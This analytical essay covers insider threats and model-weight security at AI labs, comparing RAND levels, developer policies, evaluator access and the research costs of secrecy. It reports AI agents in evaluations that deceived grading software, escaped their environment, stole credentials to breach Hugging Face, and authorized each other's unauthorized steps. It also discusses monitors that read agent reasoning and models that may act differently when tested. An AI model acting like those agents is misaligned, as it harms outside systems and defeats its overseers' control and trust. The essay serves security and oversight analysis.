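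Reading an agent's reasoning partly makes up for the lack of a baseline. Monitoring software can look for a stated plan to get around a restriction, which it can't do with an employee. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident were very open in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the grading software. Future models may reveal less in their reasoning, especially if they learn that it is monitored.

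By July the monitors covered most use of internal coding agents and many large training runs, but OpenAI acknowledged that they didn't run on the evaluations behind the incident. Agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards were working without these monitors. Business Today reported that by the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

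OpenAI also replayed the July activity through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favoured the system because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors. The September alert is better evidence because it concerned a new event, but it is only one case.

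OpenAI estimated that monitoring models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power they use. False alarms also create work for people. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 interactions, 20 million interactions would produce 2,000 false alarms.

Even a fast alert may come too late to stop weights from being copied out. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At 10 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte model could be copied out twice in that hour, so monitoring of agents or staff must be combined with a tight egress limit to protect weights.

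### Insiders, software or a third kind of requester?

The first draft of the SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, leaves out measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Developers who follow the draft still have to decide how to treat an agent that already works inside the boundary.

One answer is to treat agents as software. VentureBeat's *The credential that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face* describes the breach as a failure to manage machine identities and permissions. On this view, the agents escaped in an unusual way, but they got into Hugging Face's production systems by ordinary credential theft, which companies already know how to limit. The 956 secrets support this argument, because an account that can read far too much is dangerous whatever program runs under it.

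Most programs stop when a server refuses a request, but some of OpenAI's agents looked for another way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their shared notes. The agents went beyond what they were allowed to do mainly when they were stuck. A developer that treats agents as ordinary software may underestimate how hard they will test each restriction.

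The argument for treating agents as insiders is that they have authorized access and can misuse it. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* defines insider threats to include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so a developer could apply the definition without deciding whether an agent has intentions. OpenAI already uses monitors to check for deception, data theft and sabotage, which a security team might also look for in an employee.

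Many defences against human insiders don't work on AI agents. An agent has no employment history to check, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. But a developer can test a model in ways it couldn't test a job applicant. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. This is useful evidence about Astra, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Some of the July agents had studied how the evaluation's grading worked and changed their plans to suit it.

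It seems most sensible to treat agents as a third kind of requester. Each agent would have its own identity, linked to the person who started it, and a permission that expires when the task ends. It could not approve another agent's request. One of the July agents hesitated over an action on Hugging Face's systems because it seemed unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued.

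The choice also affects who responds when something goes wrong. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach began, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the package service. They traced the activity to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to name in advance the teams that must respond and to decide who can halt a run.

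## What restrictions cost research and collaboration

Pausing a run to investigate an agent delays a developer's work, as do second approvals, compartments and air gaps. Advocates of open research argue that these delays do less harm than secrecy, which prevents discoveries that nobody had planned to make.

### The argument for openness

The argument concerns sharing inside a company rather than publishing to the world. It rests on three claims:

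1. Research advances by combining ideas, and the ideas often belong to different teams.
2. Nobody can list the useful combinations in advance, so a rule that shares information only with people who need it will block some of them.
3. A developer can count the hours its staff spend waiting for approval but not the discoveries they never made, so it will underestimate what its restrictions cost.

Suppose a company has 20 research projects, which make 190 possible pairs. If one pair in 50 would lead to something useful, about four pairs are worth connecting. When researchers can see only their own projects, a manager has to guess which teams to introduce to each other.

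RAND's fictional Dr Chen could get an answer about another team's training recipe because she knew the recipe existed, but a colleague who had never heard of it wouldn't think to ask. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly accept this argument. They say AI researchers are particularly hard to confine to one compartment because they often need to combine insights from several fields.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers. Those that combined earlier work in mostly conventional ways, but added a few unusual combinations, were about twice as likely to be highly cited. This suggests that a researcher needs most of what her own field knows and only occasionally something from a distant field, which nobody can identify in advance.

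There is also evidence that secrecy hinders later work. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) examines more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but they also reduced later inventions that built on it. The size of the effect may be different for compartments within an AI lab, because the wartime orders hid inventions from whole industries, while a compartment hides an idea from colleagues in the same organization.

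### The argument for restriction

Supporters of restriction reply that a thief can use a stolen method in the next training run, without repeating the failed experiments behind it. They also doubt that most employees would miss the access they lose. Dr Chen needed only a summary of the recipe, and an engineer who works on customer billing doesn't need the summary.

They also argue that good tools can make approval quick. Suppose 200 researchers each make two access requests a week, and each request holds the researcher up for two hours. The company loses 800 hours a week, the work of 20 full-time researchers. If software settles each request in six minutes, the loss falls to 40 hours, the work of one.

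Such software seems feasible. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that AI models now sort almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. The models also search for accounts with more privileges than they need, a job that would otherwise take staff time. He gives no figures for the time saved, though, and the post recommends OpenAI's own products. Attackers would also be tempted to deceive a model that grants access, and deception matters more there than for a model that only sorts alerts.

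Quick approval, however, helps only with requests that somebody thinks to make. The value of secrecy also depends on how long an idea gives a lab an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. Putting a technique in a compartment that delays colleagues by a month makes little sense if rivals will probably discover it within that time.

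### Secrecy at the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, divided the work into compartments and wanted scientists to spend all their time on the bomb. But according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted with some success that its scientists remain an academic community.

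Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists from separate divisions could hear about each other's work. Groves objected at first but came to accept it. Ben Diven, who worked at the laboratory, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that all staff members, probably several hundred people, could attend and that Oppenheimer let them discuss everything. Diven calls the colloquia "one of the most important things".

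In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, Feynman (1985) describes young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months, which is nine times the rate. Knowing the purpose may account for only part of the gain, because Feynman had also taken charge of the group by then and the technicians had improved their methods. But some of those improvements probably required understanding the work.

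The scientists were a small part of the Manhattan Project. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that Groves saw their work as only one of many critical components. Much of the rest was construction and manufacturing, which people could often do well without knowing its purpose. Even there, secrecy could be dangerous. Feynman describes how staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant stored uranium in water, not knowing that water slows neutrons and so allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction. Visitors from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer insisted that the plant's staff learn enough physics to avoid it.

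Openness inside Los Alamos also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Compartments wouldn't have kept that design from him, because he worked on it, but they might have limited what else he learned.

This history supports free discussion within a vetted group more than it supports letting a whole company read everything. Los Alamos was a guarded site with a single goal, and its scientists couldn't leave for a competitor that paid more. It resembles an air-gapped research office more than a companywide chat channel. Much of the evidence also comes from people remembering a success, and they may give too much credit to the parts they enjoyed.

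### Where the costs fall

Delay should be the easiest effect of restrictions to measure, because an access system can record when a request arrives and when someone approves it. RAND's report describes the steps but not how long they take. In its scenarios, Dr Chen reads the recipe directly at ISL1, but at ISL5 at least four people have to handle one answer, including two researchers who prepare it and a security officer who reviews it. Productivity measurements from Anthropic's high-security prototype would be better evidence than RAND's scenarios or wartime memories.

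Compartments also cause duplicated work, because a team can't learn from failures it never hears about. If five teams each spend two weeks on the same dead end, the company wastes eight team-weeks. A shared list of failed experiments would prevent this, but it would be almost as useful to a rival as to the company.

At ISL4, some rules affect researchers' lives outside the office. Researchers may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations, and they need permission for some foreign travel. The company also reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work. Staff who handle sensitive insights can't use AI coding assistants hosted by another company. A frontier developer can run its own assistant, so this rule would hinder it less than it would hinder most firms.

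These restrictions make hiring harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV. At ISL5, only people cleared under a single country's system may see certain insights, which would exclude many foreign researchers.

In 1943, Groves's security staff refused to clear Oppenheimer because of his past associations. Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* reproduces an account in which Groves says he read the original evidence himself and ordered the clearance because Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk. A rule without exceptions could have kept the project's most important scientist out. But a manager in a hurry could make the same argument for a spy, so someone outside the project should probably review such exceptions.

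Security work also takes engineers away from other jobs. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. If they stay for three months, the company loses a sixteenth of its annual production engineering. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, which would amount to about 38 engineer-years over three months. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the move as temporary and part of an earlier push on security, reliability and privacy, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as new and mainly about security.

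These figures overstate how much access restrictions hinder research. The engineers normally build and run products, so customers may notice their absence before researchers do. Some of the work makes up for earlier neglect. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company had not regularly checked its internal tools for security problems, though employees often modified them. OpenAI says it now checks them regularly.

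### Are the costs worth paying?

RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong security for insights is expensive, and those who stressed the cost generally didn't dispute the need for such security. They disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the cost for a particular company. Their backgrounds seem to have influenced some of their answers. Several experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against a state.

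The disagreement is mainly about the upper levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden and that staff begin to notice the constraints at ISL3. They describe ISL4 and ISL5 as a fundamentally different way of operating.

To settle the question, the experts would need to know how much restrictions slow research, how much they reduce the chance of theft, and how large the developer's lead is. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer is one year ahead of its nearest rival, and a theft of its research would erase that lead. Restrictions that slow its research by 5 percent set it back about 18 days a year, so they protect the lead on balance only if they reduce the annual chance of such a theft by more than five percentage points. If they slow research by 20 percent, the reduction must exceed 20 points. A developer only three months ahead has less to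 lose, so it would need a 20-point reduction to justify even the 5 percent slowdown.

RAND's report doesn't give the slowdown or the change in the chance of theft. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public from a stolen model or method. Since the company bears only part of that harm, it may choose weaker security than the public would want.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition settles the tradeoff between speed and security in practice. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. His claim describes the pressure on executives but doesn't show that they are right to give in to it. A company that moves fast but has its research stolen also speeds up its rival.

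Frenkel and colleagues report an episode that fits DePue's description, though OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that new models lacked adequate monitoring during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and added no protections. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its work to improve security, and so lost some of the time it had tried to save.

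### Safety research and the value of a second look

Safety teams, such as those working on interpretability, often need deeper access than product teams. A team studying whether a model deceives its graders, for example, needs the model's raw reasoning as well as its answers.

Safety researchers may also need to know how the model was trained, and a compartment is likely to hide that information. eSecurity Planet describes an experiment in which flawed training incentives led to broader misaligned behaviour. A researcher who sees such behaviour but can't see the incentives will have trouble finding the cause.

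Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check a result. Suppose a safety study wrongly concludes that a model is harmless, and each reader has a 20 percent chance of noticing the mistake. Two readers have a 36 percent chance of catching it, and ten have an 89 percent chance. But if each reader has a 1 percent chance of being compromised over a year, going from two readers to ten raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 2 percent to almost 10 percent.

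Sharing most safety results widely seems worth the risk. The developer can share these results and the test code while keeping the training recipe in its compartment. Instructions for defeating a safeguard need tighter limits, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

Unclear rules about confidential information may discourage researchers from sharing even what evaluators need. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an internal review that it said had found breaches of clear rules on handling such information. The Associated Press reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to it was part of his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing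 material.

OpenAI disputes their account and says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It has not given more specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, other researchers may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. A written list of what they may share, and a named person who can approve anything else the same day, would make them less likely to hesitate.

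### Outside evaluators and the access-risk matrix

An outside evaluator can check a developer's safety claims independently, but involving one also adds people and computers that the developer doesn't control. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) aims to make this trade-off easier to manage. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the report with support from Google. The report draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI developers and evaluation groups.

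The report uses three levels of access. AL1 lets the evaluator send questions and see the answers. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, which may include raw reasoning, some activations or the ability to fine-tune. AL3 gives full access to the weights, the training data and detailed documentation. An evaluator with only AL1 access may be wrong about why a model behaves as it does, because it can't see how the model works.

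The report's access-risk matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without this access. "Medium" means the access helps considerably but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little.

Suppose a non-profit has three weeks to find out whether a new model hides its abilities during tests. The non-profit asks for the model's raw reasoning, activations from five layers, and the results of the developer's own tests, all of which fall under AL2.

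| Request | Main risks in the matrix | Suitable controls from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and raw reasoning | Bypassing safeguards: high; model theft through imitation: medium | A fixed testing period, limits on queries, a ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
| Activations from five layers | Model theft: high; accidental exposure: high | A protected environment that blocks exports, with logged sessions |
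| The developer's test results | Accidental exposure: high; bypassing safeguards: medium | Secure storage, staff training, a duty to report any leak |

Stolen credentials are a medium risk for all three requests, so the evaluator's staff should use hardware keys, and their accounts should expire automatically when the three weeks end.

The evaluator might also want to fine-tune the model, since this can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. The power to change a model has four high ratings in the matrix: for altering its behaviour, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm, and keeping access after permission ends. Refusing this request would make the evaluation less reliable. The developer could instead let the evaluator fine-tune a temporary copy through an interface, and delete the copy afterwards.

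The matrix is too coarse for some decisions because it gives reading a few activations the same high theft rating as reading all the weights. In the earlier example, a thief needed recordings from 16,384 different tokens to work out one table of weights. An evaluator limited to 2,000 tokens would have far too few recordings to do this, so the developer should consider how much data the evaluator reads as well as what kind.

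The ratings also don't quite match the report's summary, which lists queries and test results as the access types with the lowest overall risk. Both have a high rating in the matrix, while access to a model's configuration has no high ratings. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want developers and evaluators to revise them as they gain experience.

Work with outside researchers and evaluators can go wrong. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Many of those researchers could have worked through an interface instead of holding a copy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards against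 hacking for the tests, and a faulty setting in an outside evaluator's environment let the models reach the internet.

Anthropic now requires evaluators who test such models before release to use isolated environments without internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and monitor the model continuously. These requirements are reasonable after the incidents, but a small non-profit may struggle to meet them without the developer's help.

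Outside evaluators can also make a developer safer. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that work with the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes "materially improved the security of our systems". It credits close cooperation between technical teams, which very narrow access would make difficult.

Hurel and colleagues describe current access decisions as ad hoc, with no agreed definition of adequate access. They propose common terms for access levels and shared security standards, but they don't measure how long evaluators wait. If the non-profit spent one of its three weeks negotiating access and proving its systems were secure, it would lose a third of its testing time. It could avoid most of that loss by agreeing on the terms and passing the security checks before the model was ready.

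## What developers have committed to, and whether insiders are covered

An outside evaluator may have to prove that its systems are secure before a developer grants it access. Outsiders have a harder time judging the developer's own security, and most of what they know about it comes from the company's promises. The value of a promise to protect weights depends on which attackers it covers, since a company could keep a promise to stop criminal gangs and still leave its own engineers able to take a model.

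### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 it set stricter protections, called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

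Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To meet this standard, Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including its egress limits and two-party authorization. Staff computers run only approved programs. Engineers must cryptographically sign their changes to the repositories that hold weights and security systems, and some changes need extra reviews. 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the minimum of the company's 5 to 10 percent target.

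The policy divides attackers into two groups:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to devise new attacks |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State-sponsored attacks that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state, willingly or under pressure |
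| "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders |

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 promises less than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders with significant access.

### What makes an insider "sophisticated"

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are basic. The distinction depends on an employee's position rather than skill, so an expert hacker in the marketing department is basic, while a new engineer who can request an hour's access is sophisticated. Anthropic's two-party authorization applies to such engineers, but the company doesn't promise that it would stop them.

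The policy doesn't define which systems "process" weights. In the earlier example of a cluster, 40 people could read the weights, 15 administered the machines, and 200 could deploy code to the server that loaded them. If only authorised readers count as sophisticated, the promise excludes 40 people. If access to the server is enough, it excludes all 255 and covers only employees who would already have difficulty taking the weights. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 4 percent among the 40 and 23 percent among the 255.

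Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026). Eight days after widening the exclusion, the company announced that it had activated ASL-3. Critics objected that it had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic gives its defence in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, than from theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it worries mainly about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which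 doesn't require theft.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the point about numbers is weaker. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but no less harmful, because one of them could post the weights publicly. Meta's LLaMA spread this way in 2023.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". It stated this as an intention, without setting a date or a test.

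### Are data-centre staff insiders?

Claude also runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees don't work for Anthropic. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put the company in breach of its policy:

1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at cloud companies.
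2. The weights are in many ordinary data centres, to judge from the number of regions where customers can use Claude.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Habryka complained that the policy promised something Anthropic wasn't doing. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and guessed there was a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

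Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all its deployments without exception, including those in the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. He cited a definition of insiders from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support him, since on this reading an "insider" can work for another company.

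Habryka called that an extreme stretch of the word. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and the exclusion is in a footnote to those two words. A separate requirement is to show that models on partners' premises meet the same standard. A reader of this policy would have little reason to count an executive at Google as an insider, although security specialists often count contractors as insiders.

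Karnofsky later narrowed his reading. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, and even after asking around he didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process weights. He regarded partners' staff with only physical access to the machines as in scope. This answer is better than his first, but it makes step 4 of Habryka's argument crucial, because Anthropic would then have to be well protected against those staff.

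A defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro system, whose design gives Amazon's staff no way to access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. The memory attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025 support his point, although a real thief would also have to tamper with a running machine unnoticed.

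Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval of access, so it probably didn't forget about partners' staff. However, outsiders can't tell how well the partners comply, and Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Anthropic could at least settle the dispute about meaning by replacing "insider" with a list that says whether its own employees, contractors, cloud administrators, data-centre technicians and partners' executives are each in scope.

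### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy had presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments.

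The recommendations are much stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" couldn't use it to contribute much to a catastrophe. The controls would apply to employees and contractors, including the chief executive, and would have to prevent theft, misuse of internal tools and unauthorised changes to models.

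Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard alone. It would delay development to contain catastrophic risk if it had clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors had strong protections and its own were worse. Neither condition would apply in a close race against competitors with weak protections, though the company says it remains free to pause.

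For now, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The new text omits the footnote on insiders, but Anthropic still doesn't promise to stop the people the footnote excluded. Under a provision in the recommendations that bears on the cloud dispute, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google competes with Anthropic and also hosts Claude, so Anthropic might not need to defend against it under such a regime.

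Anthropic's specific plans for insiders are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that the company says are "not hard commitments". By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. By July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements.

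These goals would help, but the first would only detect a theft. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of roadmap goals, includes a proposal to study whether the company could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, which could have done more to stop administrators from reading the weights. The proposal was one of several candidates in February, but the company chose two other projects in April. One of them produced a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could expose an insider who secretly altered or replaced a model, but not one who copied it.

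### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale instead of its own list of attackers. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may have no promised protection against a dishonest employee, although a model that speeds up AI research would have it. Like Anthropic's stricter standards, these are recommendations for the whole industry.

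The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security measures for models that reach its "High" level of capability, including least privilege, just-in-time access, approval by more than one person and independent audits. It doesn't specify which insiders it covers and which it excludes. This avoids Anthropic's problem with definitions, but it also leaves outsiders unable to say that OpenAI has broken a promise, since a company can have all these measures and still let one administrator take a model.

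OpenAI announced another internal security sprint in November 2026, after the reforms that followed the Hugging Face attack. The sprint may well fix important weaknesses. To show that it had reduced insider risk, OpenAI would need to report a result, such as how many people could access the weights on their own before and after the sprint.

### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

RAND's 2024 report described what each security level should achieve but left much of the detail to developers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls for the level meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, compared with the 38 vectors of all kinds in its 2024 report.

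The catalogue already covers most of the access controls that matter here, including least privilege, personnel screening and *dual authorization*, its name for two-party authorization. It also includes *separation of duties*, which keeps one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process, and *information flow enforcement*, which controls where data may go. Each entry is specific enough for an auditor to test, unlike a promise to be "highly protected".

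SL3 has 262 controls and Anthropic has 100 or so, but these counts don't show how their strictness compares, because a company may count as one control what a catalogue splits into five. Comparing them would require going through the controls one by one, and Anthropic hasn't published its full list.

RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months. A developer that started when the proposal came out would finish between February and August 2027, around the time of Anthropic's July goal. The estimate weakens the argument that protection against insiders has to wait for new hardware, as parts of SL5 do. But it is a forecast, and a developer with many data centres and old internal tools could easily take longer.

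### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta has refused.

The code is unusually direct about insiders. Each signatory must name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders. The listed measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, or who could reach the systems that manage this access. That covers nearly everyone with effective access. Signatories must also authorise only the people and programs that need access, require multi-factor authentication, and audit this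 access at least every six months. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". Developers therefore have to address insiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. It requires them to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This may encourage developers to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

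The two systems also differ on reporting. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose model was stolen and quietly used by a competitor might have nothing to report. The European code asks signatories to report a serious breach involving the theft of weights to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days, though the public may still not hear about it.

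### How outsiders could check

Some of the evidence that would test these promises already exists, though companies keep much of it private.

| Evidence | What exists today |
|---|---|
| Number of people with effective access | None of these three developers publishes it |
| Tests by outside attackers | Anthropic hires testers and pays for reports of flaws; Cathedral has tested Anthropic, and OpenAI has announced that it will test its defences too |
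| Security audits | General certificates, and private reviews of Anthropic's ASL-3 design |
| Review of risk reports | Anthropic's policy provides for it, but requires it only in some cases |
| Published incidents | Several from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, some of which outsiders discovered first |

A count of the people who can get the weights would be the most informative addition. A developer could publish how many people are authorised to read the weights, how many could obtain them alone by any route, and how many in each group work for other companies. These numbers wouldn't identify anyone or reveal how the systems work. They might tell an attacker roughly how many people he could try to bribe, but that risk seems small compared with the benefit of letting outsiders compare developers. An auditor would have to confirm the numbers, since a company could otherwise count only the people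 on its permission list.

General audits aren't designed to find every such person. Anthropic holds certificates including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which show that an outside auditor has examined its security processes. Its 2025 policy also called for an audit of a sample of its controls. If 100 of a company's 2,000 access permissions are improper, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only five are improper, the chance is 14 percent. Sampling can therefore detect widespread carelessness, but it would probably miss a single forgotten administrator account, which is enough for a theft. For access to weights, the auditor should check every permission and every exception.

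Penetration tests can also miss insider threats if the testers always start from outside. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to simulate insider threats as well. A useful test would give testers an ordinary engineer's laptop and account and have them try to extract a harmless file the size of a model. A second round could start with an administrator's account, or with a technician's access to a partner's data centre. After fixing what the testers found, the developer could publish which starting points let them reach the file and how long its staff took to notice.

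Anthropic has gone further than a certificate by allowing outside experts to review its risk reports. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they receive an almost complete text, and they publish their comments. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a model passes the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewers assess Anthropic's description of its security rather than the systems themselves. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't judge the results.

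Employees can check more than a reviewer who sees only documents. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and they can report violations anonymously. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to giving the full text to all staff with regular clearance. The company narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely, but this also reduced the number of people who could notice a false claim.

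Published incidents are often the most specific evidence about a company's security, though also the least comfortable for the company. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack revealed a shared credential and hundreds of exposed secrets, which a general description of its security would not have mentioned. A lack of published incidents is much harder to interpret, because a theft may go undetected. Until Google connected its records of Linwei Ding's uploads, it could have honestly reported that it knew of no theft.
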